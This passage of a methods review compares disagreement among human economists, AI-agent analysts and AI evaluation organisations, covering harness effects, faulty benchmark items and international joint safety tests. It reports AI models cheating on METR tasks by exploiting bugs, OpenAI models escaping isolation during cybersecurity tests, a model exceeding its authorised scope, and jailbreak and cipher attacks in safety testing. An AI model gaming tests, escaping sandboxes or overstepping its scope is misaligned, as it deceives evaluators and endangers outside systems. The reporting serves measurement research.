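The estimates in the shared-design stage formed two clusters, one near the typical result of the free stage and a smaller one near the higher result that most teams later got from the clean data. Huntington-Klein and Portner found that the second cluster came largely from teams that had matched the definition exactly. A shared rule can therefore increase the spread when only some teams follow it. Suppose the estimates of teams that ignore a rule lie evenly between 2 and 4, and those of teams that follow it lie evenly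 between 4 and 6. Each group alone has an interquartile range of 1. If half the teams follow the rule, the estimates lie evenly between 2 and 6 and the interquartile range is 2, so the teams would agree more closely if none of them followed the rule, although their answers might be worse.

A wrongly defined group could also explain why so many estimates were low. If a fifth of a team's treated group were ineligible, the programme could not have affected them, and a true effect of 5 points would be estimated at about 4. Huntington-Klein and Portner did not test this explanation, and it would not account for every departure.

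The smaller samples probably also added to the spread. When a team drops a random tenth of its data, its estimate typically moves by about a third of its standard error. Given the median standard errors above, this shift is about 0.2 points in the free stage and 0.5 in the shared-design stage. Small differences in sample selection therefore change estimates more once a rule has restricted every team to a narrow group.

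Organisers could catch many of these departures with little effort by applying the rules themselves first and telling every team how many records should remain. A team that gets 48,000 instead of about 19,000 will then know to check its code. This works only for rules with one correct result. It would not have helped the earthquake teams of 2008, because their rules did not define which earthquakes were aftershocks.

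### What pre-cleaned data removed and what remained

The organisers' dataset almost eliminated the differences in sample selection. Most teams reported 17,382 people or three fewer, depending on whether they dropped three people with no recorded education. At least one team restricted the sample to 7,833 people despite being told not to. The largest reported sample was 17,832, which looks like 17,382 with two digits swapped. The teams reported their sample sizes in a survey, and the organisers did not check them against the code.

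Because every team used data on the same people, the remaining spread of 2.4 points comes from method and reporting. If the estimates are roughly bell-shaped, variance is proportional to the square of the spread, so the clean-data stage had about $(2.4/4.0)^2$, or 36%, of the variance of the shared-design stage. On this rough calculation, nearly two thirds of the earlier variance came from how the teams had selected and prepared the data. The fall in spread is statistically weak, so this estimate is too. It also covers more than exclusion choices, because the organisers fixed coding errors and supplied simplified background variables at the same time.

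All teams did the stages in the same order, so practice might have helped too. No group did the same version three times to show how much practice helped. However, a team's estimate in one stage hardly predicted its estimate in the next, with a correlation of about 0.2 between the free and shared-design stages and 0.08 between the shared-design and clean-data stages.

Pre-cleaning also raised the median effect from 3.2 to 5.0 points, although teams were still instructed to estimate the same quantity. The earlier rise from 3.0 to 3.2 is less meaningful, because the question covered eligible people of all ages in the free stage but only those aged 26 to 30 in the later stages.

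The choices left to the teams in the clean-data stage were those that referees normally examine. The teams disagreed most about which background variables to adjust for. Across all three stages, they used 333 different sets of variables in 435 submissions, and 64% of submissions used a set that no other submission did. The choice of variables made surprisingly little difference to the results. The average effect was 5.4 points in analyses that included the variable that went with the largest effects, and 3.1 points in those that included the variable that went with the smallest. Comparing only these two extremes overstates how much the choice mattered.

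How a variable entered the equation mattered somewhat more. The estimated effect averaged 5.8 points in analyses that modelled the effect of age as a straight line, and 2.4 points in those that adjusted for each age separately. The teams chose these forms themselves and differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the form caused the difference.

Huntington-Klein and Portner also tried to explain the variation in estimates by the type of regression, the use of survey weights and the adjustment of the standard errors. These choices explained 16% of the variance in the free stage and only 2% in the clean-data stage. In the clean-data stage, they explained a third of the variation in whether the result was significant, since they directly affect the standard error.

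Single exclusion choices had small effects as well. In the shared-design stage, the median effect was 2.8 points among teams that required people in the treated group to have immigrated before 2007, and 3.4 points among teams that also accepted 2007 itself. For most other conditions, too few teams made the same alternative choice to allow a useful comparison. Each team's selection combines many small rules, and this experiment shows their combined effect much better than the effect of any single rule.

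### Did the teams answer the same question?

The most important objection to many-analysts studies is that the teams may have been estimating different things. Auspurg and Brüderl raised it in 2021 after reanalysing the red-card study. The question "are referees more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players?" could be about the total difference in red cards, for instance, or about the difference that remains after adjusting for a player's position. If one team estimates the first and another estimates the second, their results can differ without contradicting each other.

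Huntington-Klein and Portner added the shared-design stage partly to test whether vague wording caused most of the spread in results. If it had, a precise design should have reduced the spread, but it did not. This argument is only partly convincing, because most teams did not implement the precise definition and so were still, in practice, estimating the effect for different groups of people. All teams had the same target quantity on paper in the shared-design stage, but their code came close to targeting the same quantity only in the clean-data stage.

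The objection is a reason to discount any spread caused by a vague question when judging whether economists are competent. But that spread still matters when deciding if two published results are comparable, because published studies have vague questions too.

### Would teams do better with their own data?

Another objection is that the participants did not choose the data or the question, and may have worked less carefully than they do on their own research. About 40% of those who finished had worked in labour or immigration economics, the fields closest to the task. This experience did not visibly help them follow the rules. Of the 59 researchers who had it, 19 (32%) matched the treated group exactly, compared with 28 of the 86 others (33%).

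The flat payment could have attracted people who wanted $2,000 for little effort. Because the budget covered only 200 people, the organisers put eligible applicants in random order and guaranteed payment to the first 200. Those just inside the limit were no more likely to complete the free stage than those just outside it. This is some evidence that money was not the main motive, but it does not measure how carefully anyone worked.

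Real research also goes through more checking. After each stage, the organisers had two thirds of the participants review each other's work in pairs, and found no consistent effect on the results. This was a weak test of peer review, because participants did not have to satisfy their reviewers, whereas a journal can refuse to publish until an author responds. Fewer than 30 participants revised their work after any one stage.

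This objection is weaker when teams share a database, since they too receive data that somebody else collected, though they may still care more about the result. The earthquake teams spent five years on their first models and discussed them throughout, so they probably caught many mistakes like the reversed veteran code. There is less reason to think more time would have settled their differences of judgement, such as whether to keep aftershocks.

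### Spread and error

Nobody knows the true effect of DACA on full-time work, so the experiment cannot show which teams came closest to it. Any mistake the organisers made in preparing the dataset would have affected all 145 teams.

Huntington-Klein and Portner do not think the ideal spread is zero, because researchers often have good reasons to depart from what others do, and they acknowledge that fixed standards could lead everyone to the same wrong answer. But they object that economists have no standards for data preparation and seldom report how they prepared their data. Journals increasingly require authors to publish their code, but that code often starts from an already prepared dataset, so it omits the steps that differed most in this experiment.

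Missing documentation also makes a published analysis harder to repeat. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), AI systems tried to reproduce a published table. The persistent errors the researchers inspected came mainly from information the original study had not released and from an inconsistency in its printed values.

### AI agents as the analysts

AI agents can now carry out a whole statistical analysis, so organisers can run a many-analysts study with hundreds of them and change one condition at a time. These experiments provide further evidence on the objections, although the choices identified in them are mostly about method and measurement.

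*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used 150 agents, 100 running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 50 on Claude Opus. All of them received the same New York Stock Exchange trading records and tested the same six hypotheses about market trends. For each hypothesis, a single analytical choice accounted for much of the spread in the agents' results, in one case 95% of the variance.

One hypothesis concerned trading volume. Agents that measured it in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because if the average share price rises by about 11% a year, the number of shares traded can fall while their total value grows. The agents had estimated two different quantities under one name, which is the problem Auspurg and Brüderl described.

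*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* reports an experiment in which AI agents received a dataset, a hypothesis and a pre-specified target quantity. The agents still often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and did so with all three datasets tested. Changing the AI model, or the kind of analyst it was told to be, shifted the results even among analyses that an AI judge had approved.

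Bad analyses alone do not explain this. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a later paper on the same subject, 86% of the reports in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) passed the AI review. The researchers had also sorted the agents' decisions into a fixed list of categories, but about a third of the 1,120 decisions they recovered did not fit any of them. In one example, a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion. A multiverse analysis could miss such a decision, because it can only vary the decisions that somebody thought to list.

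*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested AI agents on reusing published neuroscience data and found that they sometimes filtered trials, neurons or recording sessions inconsistently or without justification. Most errors varied between repeated runs of the same task, so even a single AI system may select different data when it repeats an analysis.

The most direct evidence that spread and error are different comes from a repeat of a finance experiment that originally involved 164 human teams. *AI “Errors”* (2026) reports that AI models used a narrower set of methods than the humans and agreed with one another much more closely, but that on complex tasks their estimates were systematically higher or lower than the human ones. The human estimates are not known to be correct either, but someone who saw only the AI results would not have known that another large group of analysts got different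 answers.

Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) presents a paper by Serafin Grundl in which humans and AI systems usually had similar median estimates of a causal effect. The AI estimates still varied considerably, but the human estimates included more extreme results.

Agents can also agree because they share habits. In the stock-market experiment, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured market efficiency with autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used variance ratios. A study that used only Opus would have found complete agreement on this choice. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged, much as peer review had among the economists. The spread fell sharply when the agents saw the five highest-rated papers, which *When AI Analysts Disagree* attributes to imitation. The agents had converged on the methods in those papers,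 and would have done so whether or not the methods were good.

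## When different organisations run the same AI test

Unlike the teams in the many-analysts studies, organisations that share an AI test each produce their own outcomes, so their results can differ because of how they run and mark the test as well as how they analyse it. There are few direct comparisons between organisations, and much of the best evidence comes from organisations that ran or marked a test in several ways and published all the results. Two organisations that had each picked a different one of those ways would have disagreed by about as much as the published results differ.

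### Runs in which the system cheated

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026). METR's estimate from the same runs was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

These figures are *50% time horizons*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

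$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 2 hours and $\beta = 1$, the agent should pass 80% of runs on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

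| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the estimate moves so much. Suppose all the evidence comes from 30 runs on tasks that take a person 16 hours. The model passes 10 honestly, fails 10 and cheats in 10. If $p$ is the pass rate, solving the equation for the horizon gives

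$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the horizon is 8 hours if the tester counts the cheating runs as failures, 16 if the tester leaves them out and 32 if the tester counts them as successes. With a flatter curve, $\beta = 0.5$, the horizons are 4, 16 and 64 hours. The way the tester counts ten disputed runs can therefore change the horizon fourfold or sixteenfold, depending on the steepness of the curve.

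The three ways of counting also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the job within the rules, while counting it as success measures how often the model passes by any means, including bugs that may exist only in the test. Leaving the cheating runs out is presumably meant to measure what the model could do if it always tried honestly, but this works only if the remaining runs are typical. In Sol's case, METR had no runs left for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

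METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. The lowest looks the most reasonable, but it depends on METR having caught the cheating. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. A second organisation with less thorough checks would count more cheating as success and report a longer horizon. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the model might cheat more or less often in a second organisation's tests.

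The test was also running out of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes, because otherwise the estimate has no upper limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours.

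METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response.

### Other choices behind a time horizon

METR also excludes failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, so a task that defeats slower people can look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for these attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

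The doubling time, or how long the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. If horizons double every four months, raising all of them by 40% is equivalent to moving the whole trend about two months earlier. Two organisations could therefore disagree about how capable a model is but agree about the pace of progress. The analysis is by one pseudonymous author, and AI wrote almost all of the code. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong as well, and the author did not have the data to check.

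Teams also choose the shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this fit, difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's version also better predicted results held back from the fit.

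Results nearly agreed in one case. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and different testing software. The new estimates mostly fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones. However, METR ran both rounds itself, and estimates can easily fall within the earlier intervals when those intervals are wide. METR repeated fewer than half of its 33 earlier estimates, partly because some models were no longer available and others would have needed major changes to the harness.

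METR has since changed the tasks again, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the newer evaluations. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That should help with models like Sol, but time horizons from the old and new sets are estimated from different tasks.

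### Faulty test items

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which an AI system has to fix a bug in real software, and automatic checks decide whether it succeeded. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4%, or about 82 tasks, had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

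Suppose a system passes 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%, and a second organisation drops the 82 faulty ones. The bounds for excluded data would then be 76.1%, if the system had passed all 82, and 95.7%, if it had failed them all. The score would probably be towards the top of that range, since OpenAI had picked tasks that models tended to fail.

The audit looked for faults only among failures, so it probably missed checks that are too lax and accept bad solutions. Removing only the tasks it found faulty would therefore tend to leave scores too high.

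FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was corrected in this way. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a newer model, reports a score of 98% on the second version of that tier, which corresponds to 42 of the 43 problems.

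With so few problems, each one is worth 2.3 percentage points. Suppose for simplicity that the correction had only removed seven problems and left the rest unchanged. A system that solves 42 of the remaining 43 could have scored anywhere between 84% and 98% on the original 50. A rise of several points between an old score and a new one may be due entirely to the correction.

Testers also deliberately use only part of a benchmark. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a comparison on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in which changes to the harness raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. The comparison is fair because both harnesses were run on the same tasks, but it is nearly useless for estimating a score on the whole benchmark. Results on the other 331 tasks are unknown, so the changed harness's overall score could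 be anywhere from 14% to 81%.

### One model in two harnesses

The clearest measurement of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of small turn-based games without instructions. The AI system has to work out the rules and the aim by playing, and it gets less credit for finishing a game if it takes more actions than people do.

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same minimal set-up for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

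The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
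| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At the same effort, switching harnesses changes the score by between 36 and 81 points. The harness also changes what a tester would conclude about effort, which hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, raising effort from low to max more than triples the score, though low effort oddly scores worse than none. The higher-scoring runs also cost less. At max effort, the Provider Adapter run cost about $17,000 and the Standard run about $26,000.

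OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when its researchers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to make sense of the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. (The two versions had another small difference. OpenAI's limit was 175,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, though it says that this comes to nearly the same thing here.)

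The change roughly tripled Sol's score, while at max effort the Provider Adapter raised Astra's by a factor of only 1.6, because that score could not go above 100%. No fixed correction would convert a score from one harness into a score from the other.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its products, because its models are trained to work with those settings and users get the models with them. ARC Prize wants a shared interface so that differences between scores come from the models, and thinks that a future general AI should be able to cope with it. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is sound for anyone who wants to know how well the product works. ARC Prize's shared interface is better for comparing companies, but it is not neutral either. It disadvantages models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning, which may affect some companies'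 models more than others.

The worst option is to mix the two harnesses in one comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, against Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. The Next Web had also printed this comparison. The gap is 55 points instead of 92 when both models use the Standard harness. That is still a very large improvement, but about two fifths of the apparent gain came from the change of harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

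Gertler and colleagues collect similar cases from programming and research tests.

| Test and model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Mobile, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% (OpenCode) | 12% (Cursor) |
| CORE-Bench, hard tasks, GPT-4o | 6.7% (AutoGPT) | 21.5% (CORE-Agent) |
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 | 2.7% (an early harness) | 28.3% (CodeR) |

The sixfold difference in the top row is between about one solved task and about six, on a test of only 50. Gertler and colleagues also point out that the two harnesses did not get the same amount of computing, and a harness that lets a model work for longer may do better for that reason alone. The other two rows involve older models, and the better harnesses were designed or tuned for the kind of task in the test.

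### The harness in a safety test

Harnesses also affect safety results. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems outside the test. OpenAI then developed an evaluation of how prone its models are to do this. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the measured tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with a released product's harness and system prompt (standing instructions) instead of the research set-up.

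That is the largest ratio in any of these cases, and the evidence for it is thin. The figure comes from the developer, OpenAI, which called the experiments preliminary. It applies to one kind of behaviour in one evaluation, so it does not mean that production safeguards make models 100 times safer in general.

A ratio also doesn't show the actual rates. A fall from 50% to 0.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.01% are both 100-fold, but they describe very different systems. Low rates are also hard for a second organisation to check. If the true rate is 0.5%, a tester who makes 100 independent runs has about a 61% chance of seeing no cases, in which case they could not tell a 100-fold reduction from complete elimination.

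For the same reason, developers should state the harness alongside a safety score. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol exceeded its scope 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra 0% of the time. If OpenAI also tested Astra without safeguards, the difference comes from the models. If Astra had the safeguards, they could account for some or all of the difference.

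### Chat website or programming interface

Most testers reach a model through its API, the interface that lets other software send it requests, while most of the public use a website or app. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, checked whether this difference affects results. They put 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and OpenAI's API, with and without web search, three times each. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety.

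| Share of answers correct | API, no search | Website, no search | API, search | Website, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Without search, the website did slightly worse than the API on both tests, though the difference was statistically significant only on SafetyBench. Search lowered every score. On SafetyBench it lowered the API's score by nearly 8 points but the website's by only 1.5, which put the website ahead. An organisation that tested without search and one that tested with it would therefore disagree about which version of the product is more accurate.

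These gaps are small enough that chance matters. On BBQ without search, two API runs of the same question gave different answers 8.9% of the time, and two website runs did so 10.0% of the time. An API run and a website run differed 13.0% of the time. Much of the disagreement between the two interfaces is therefore ordinary variation between runs, though the interface adds some.

The disagreement rates also show how far apart two testers could end up with identical set-ups. If two runs of the same question disagree with probability $D$ and each tester asks $n$ questions once, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores is at most

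$$\sqrt{D/n}.$$

For these tests without search, that is between 1.5 and 2.2 points, depending on the test and the interface. Averaging three runs per question, as Encarnación and colleagues did, reduces it to about 1 point. A gap of 2.6 or 2.8 points is then hard to explain by chance alone, but two organisations that ran each question only once should expect chance to produce gaps nearly that large.

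Encarnación and colleagues left refusals out of the accuracy figures. This made almost no difference because there were only six, all on BBQ without search. Even if all six had come from the website's 594 answers, its score with refusals included would be between 78.3% and 79.3%. Excluding refusals could change the result a lot in a test that provokes many of them, and in a safety test, refusals may be what the tester wants to count.

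The experiment does not show what caused the differences. The website adds its own instructions and moderation, and Encarnación and colleagues left these in place because they wanted to test each version as people use it. They also tested only one model from one company.

### Prompt wording and scoring

Even a multiple-choice test can produce different results if testers present the questions or score the answers differently. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and ran a public ranking of them, found that three implementations of MMLU, a well-known test, gave different scores for the same models. The implementations used the same questions but worded the prompts differently and used different methods to determine a model's answer. For example, one method picks the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, while another compares the probabilities it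 assigns to the full text of each answer. The same model's answer may be recorded as B under one method and C under the other.

Testers now more often let the model write a reply and then look for the answer in it. This is closer to normal use, but the scoring method has to handle replies in different styles. In the SafetyBench results without search, 39.1% of API replies contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of replies from the website. A scoring program that works perfectly on those replies might fail to find the answer in replies that contain other text.

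On longer tasks, organisations have to decide how much credit to give for partial work. In the comparison on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the share of complete solutions rose from 25% to 43%, and the average share of previously failing checks that passed after the repair rose from 28% to 49%. For the same runs, an organisation using the second measure would report a score 3 to 6 points higher.

Human judgement can make a bigger difference. METR found that the performance of AI agents drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A program that passes every check may still be unusable. In one of METR's newer tasks, AI models designed evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Another organisation's staff might score the same work more generously,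 and automatic checks cannot settle who is right.

### Which differences were largest

The cases that use percentage points can be put in a rough order.

| Source of difference | Test | Size in points |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | 36 to 81 |
| Web search on or off | BBQ and SafetyBench | 1.5 to 8 |
| Full or partial credit | 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 3 to 6 |
| Website or API | BBQ and SafetyBench | 2 to 4 |
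| Chance, with one run per question | BBQ and SafetyBench, no search | Up to about 2 (calculated) |

Faulty items would rank second if they moved a score as far as the bounds allow. In the SWE-bench example, the bounds allow an increase of almost 16 points, but this is a limit, not a measured change.

The remaining results are ratios. The production harness reduced one unsafe tendency more than 100-fold, the treatment of cheating changed Sol's time horizon at least 24-fold, and counting failed human attempts raised horizons by up to 47%. These do not belong in the same ranking, because a modest underlying change can produce a large ratio. In the invented example with 30 runs, a change in the pass rate from one third to two thirds changed the horizon fourfold or sixteenfold.

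The order could also be different on other tests. Each row uses different questions and often a different model. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning, for example, should matter much less for a single multiple-choice question than for a long game. The harness cases are probably not typical either. People tend to publish a comparison of two harnesses when the difference is striking, and OpenAI looked for a fault in ARC Prize's set-up because Sol's score was so low.

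## Joint tests by government AI institutes

Government institutes have tried running the same AI tests together to see what gets in the way. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. (At the time it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The new name followed a meeting in San Diego, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.)

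These exercises are the closest AI counterpart to the earthquake teams that shared a database. However, the first exercise is the only one in which several institutes ran the same test separately and each published a score.

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four main models, unnamed |
| Material | Mathematics, reading and multilingual questions | 699 safety prompts, in up to ten languages | 156 tasks on fraud and leaks in nine languages; 119 cybersecurity tasks |
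| Who ran the tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore (fraud and leaks); UK, EU and Australia (cybersecurity) |
| Agreed beforehand | Model and benchmarks | Prompts, settings and scoring criteria | Tasks, tools, scoring guide and baseline settings |
| Left to each institute | Details of prompts, software and output limits | Translation and human review | Translation and human review; which cybersecurity settings to vary |

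Institutes from the UK, Singapore and Japan led both later exercises, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and its companion page, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part in both.

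### A gap that debugging closed

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise. The three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore institutes used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

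| Institute | First score | Score after debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | No change listed |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | No change listed |

The institutes shared their code and read one another's transcripts. They traced the gap to output parsing (how a program finds the final answer in the model's reply) and to limits on reasoning length. If the limit cuts off the reasoning before the answer, or the program extracts the wrong part of the reply, a problem the model can solve counts as a failure.

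The gap between the US and UK results remained at 1.6 points. The margins match one standard error for the 1,319 problems in the test, so if the errors were independent, results would be compatible at $k = 2$ if they differed by no more than about 1.6 points. The institutes used the same problems, which probably makes their errors correlated and the true limit lower. Some difference in method may therefore have remained after the debugging. It may be the UK's use of different worked examples, since the two institutes that used the same examples ended only 0.2 points apart.

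Teams start this kind of debugging when their scores disagree. If all three programs had cut off long answers at the same point, the scores would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look for the problem.

### A gap that the institutes chose

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, the institutes deliberately wrote their prompts differently. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

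$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the correct answer is two words long and the model gives four words that include both, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. A correct answer can therefore score lower because it contains extra words.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
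| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this test | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Prompting alone added up to 9.4 points to a score, which is a large effect. Because the US changed both the reasoning and the instructions, the design cannot show how much each contributed. The UK's figure describes what the model does with little help, and the US figure is closer to the most it can do, so the difference is not a bug to fix.

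Only the US ran the third benchmark, a set of general-knowledge questions in fourteen languages, so the results cannot be used to compare institutes. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The US had given it worked examples in English for every language, which may have contributed to the gap.

### Safety prompts in ten languages

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, report the institutes' second exercise, from early 2025. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). Singapore ran both systems in every language, an AI model scored the replies, and institutes with speakers of each language reviewed them. The human verdict counted wherever the AI model and the reviewers disagreed.

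On average across languages, reviewers found 85.1% of one system's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The systems were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japan's results, attacks on one system succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, while the rates for the other system were 33% and 23%.

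Only part of the prompt set was available in some languages. The Cantonese set had 148 prompts and the Farsi set 248, and neither included the 251 jailbreaking prompts, the hardest category. Omitting that category makes a language's average look better, so Vij and colleagues excluded some partly translated languages from the headline figures.

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. Comparing their results with Singapore's could have shown how much two institutes differ when almost everything is fixed, but the published account doesn't include that comparison. Repeated runs before the main test (three in English and two in Japanese) agreed well enough that the institutes based the results on one run per language.

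### How translation changed the test

Translation can change what a prompt tests. One prompt asked for the Spanish equivalent of the English word "Hello". The Malay translator changed the word to "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" is not an English word. Another prompt asked for help forging handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which sounds harmless.

The law can also differ between countries. One prompt asked for copyrighted poetry, T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese reviewer worked from a Canadian viewpoint, and the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so even a perfect translation of the request would not be a violation there.

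The models often did not reply in the language of the test. In the Japanese test, some models replied in English to 62% of one set of prompts. One system answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. The results for these languages therefore describe how a system responds to prompts in them, not how safely it writes in them.

A system can even look safe because it misunderstood a question. In one French prompt, the model had instructions to avoid discussing space travel, and the attack hid a question about the first crewed Moon landing in a simple cipher. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, so its reply was acceptable under the criteria.

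Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, and the rest to reviewers. But some replies may have differed because translation slightly changed the prompt's meaning.

### What the AI scorer missed

The AI scorer and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of verdicts in six of the ten languages. Japanese had the highest rate, 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. A common cause was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In a French example, the model's reply stated that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012", which was the password. The AI scorer marked the secret as kept.

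Japan's detailed figures for 400 prompts show what such errors do to a comparison of two systems.

| Verdicts on 400 Japanese prompts | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
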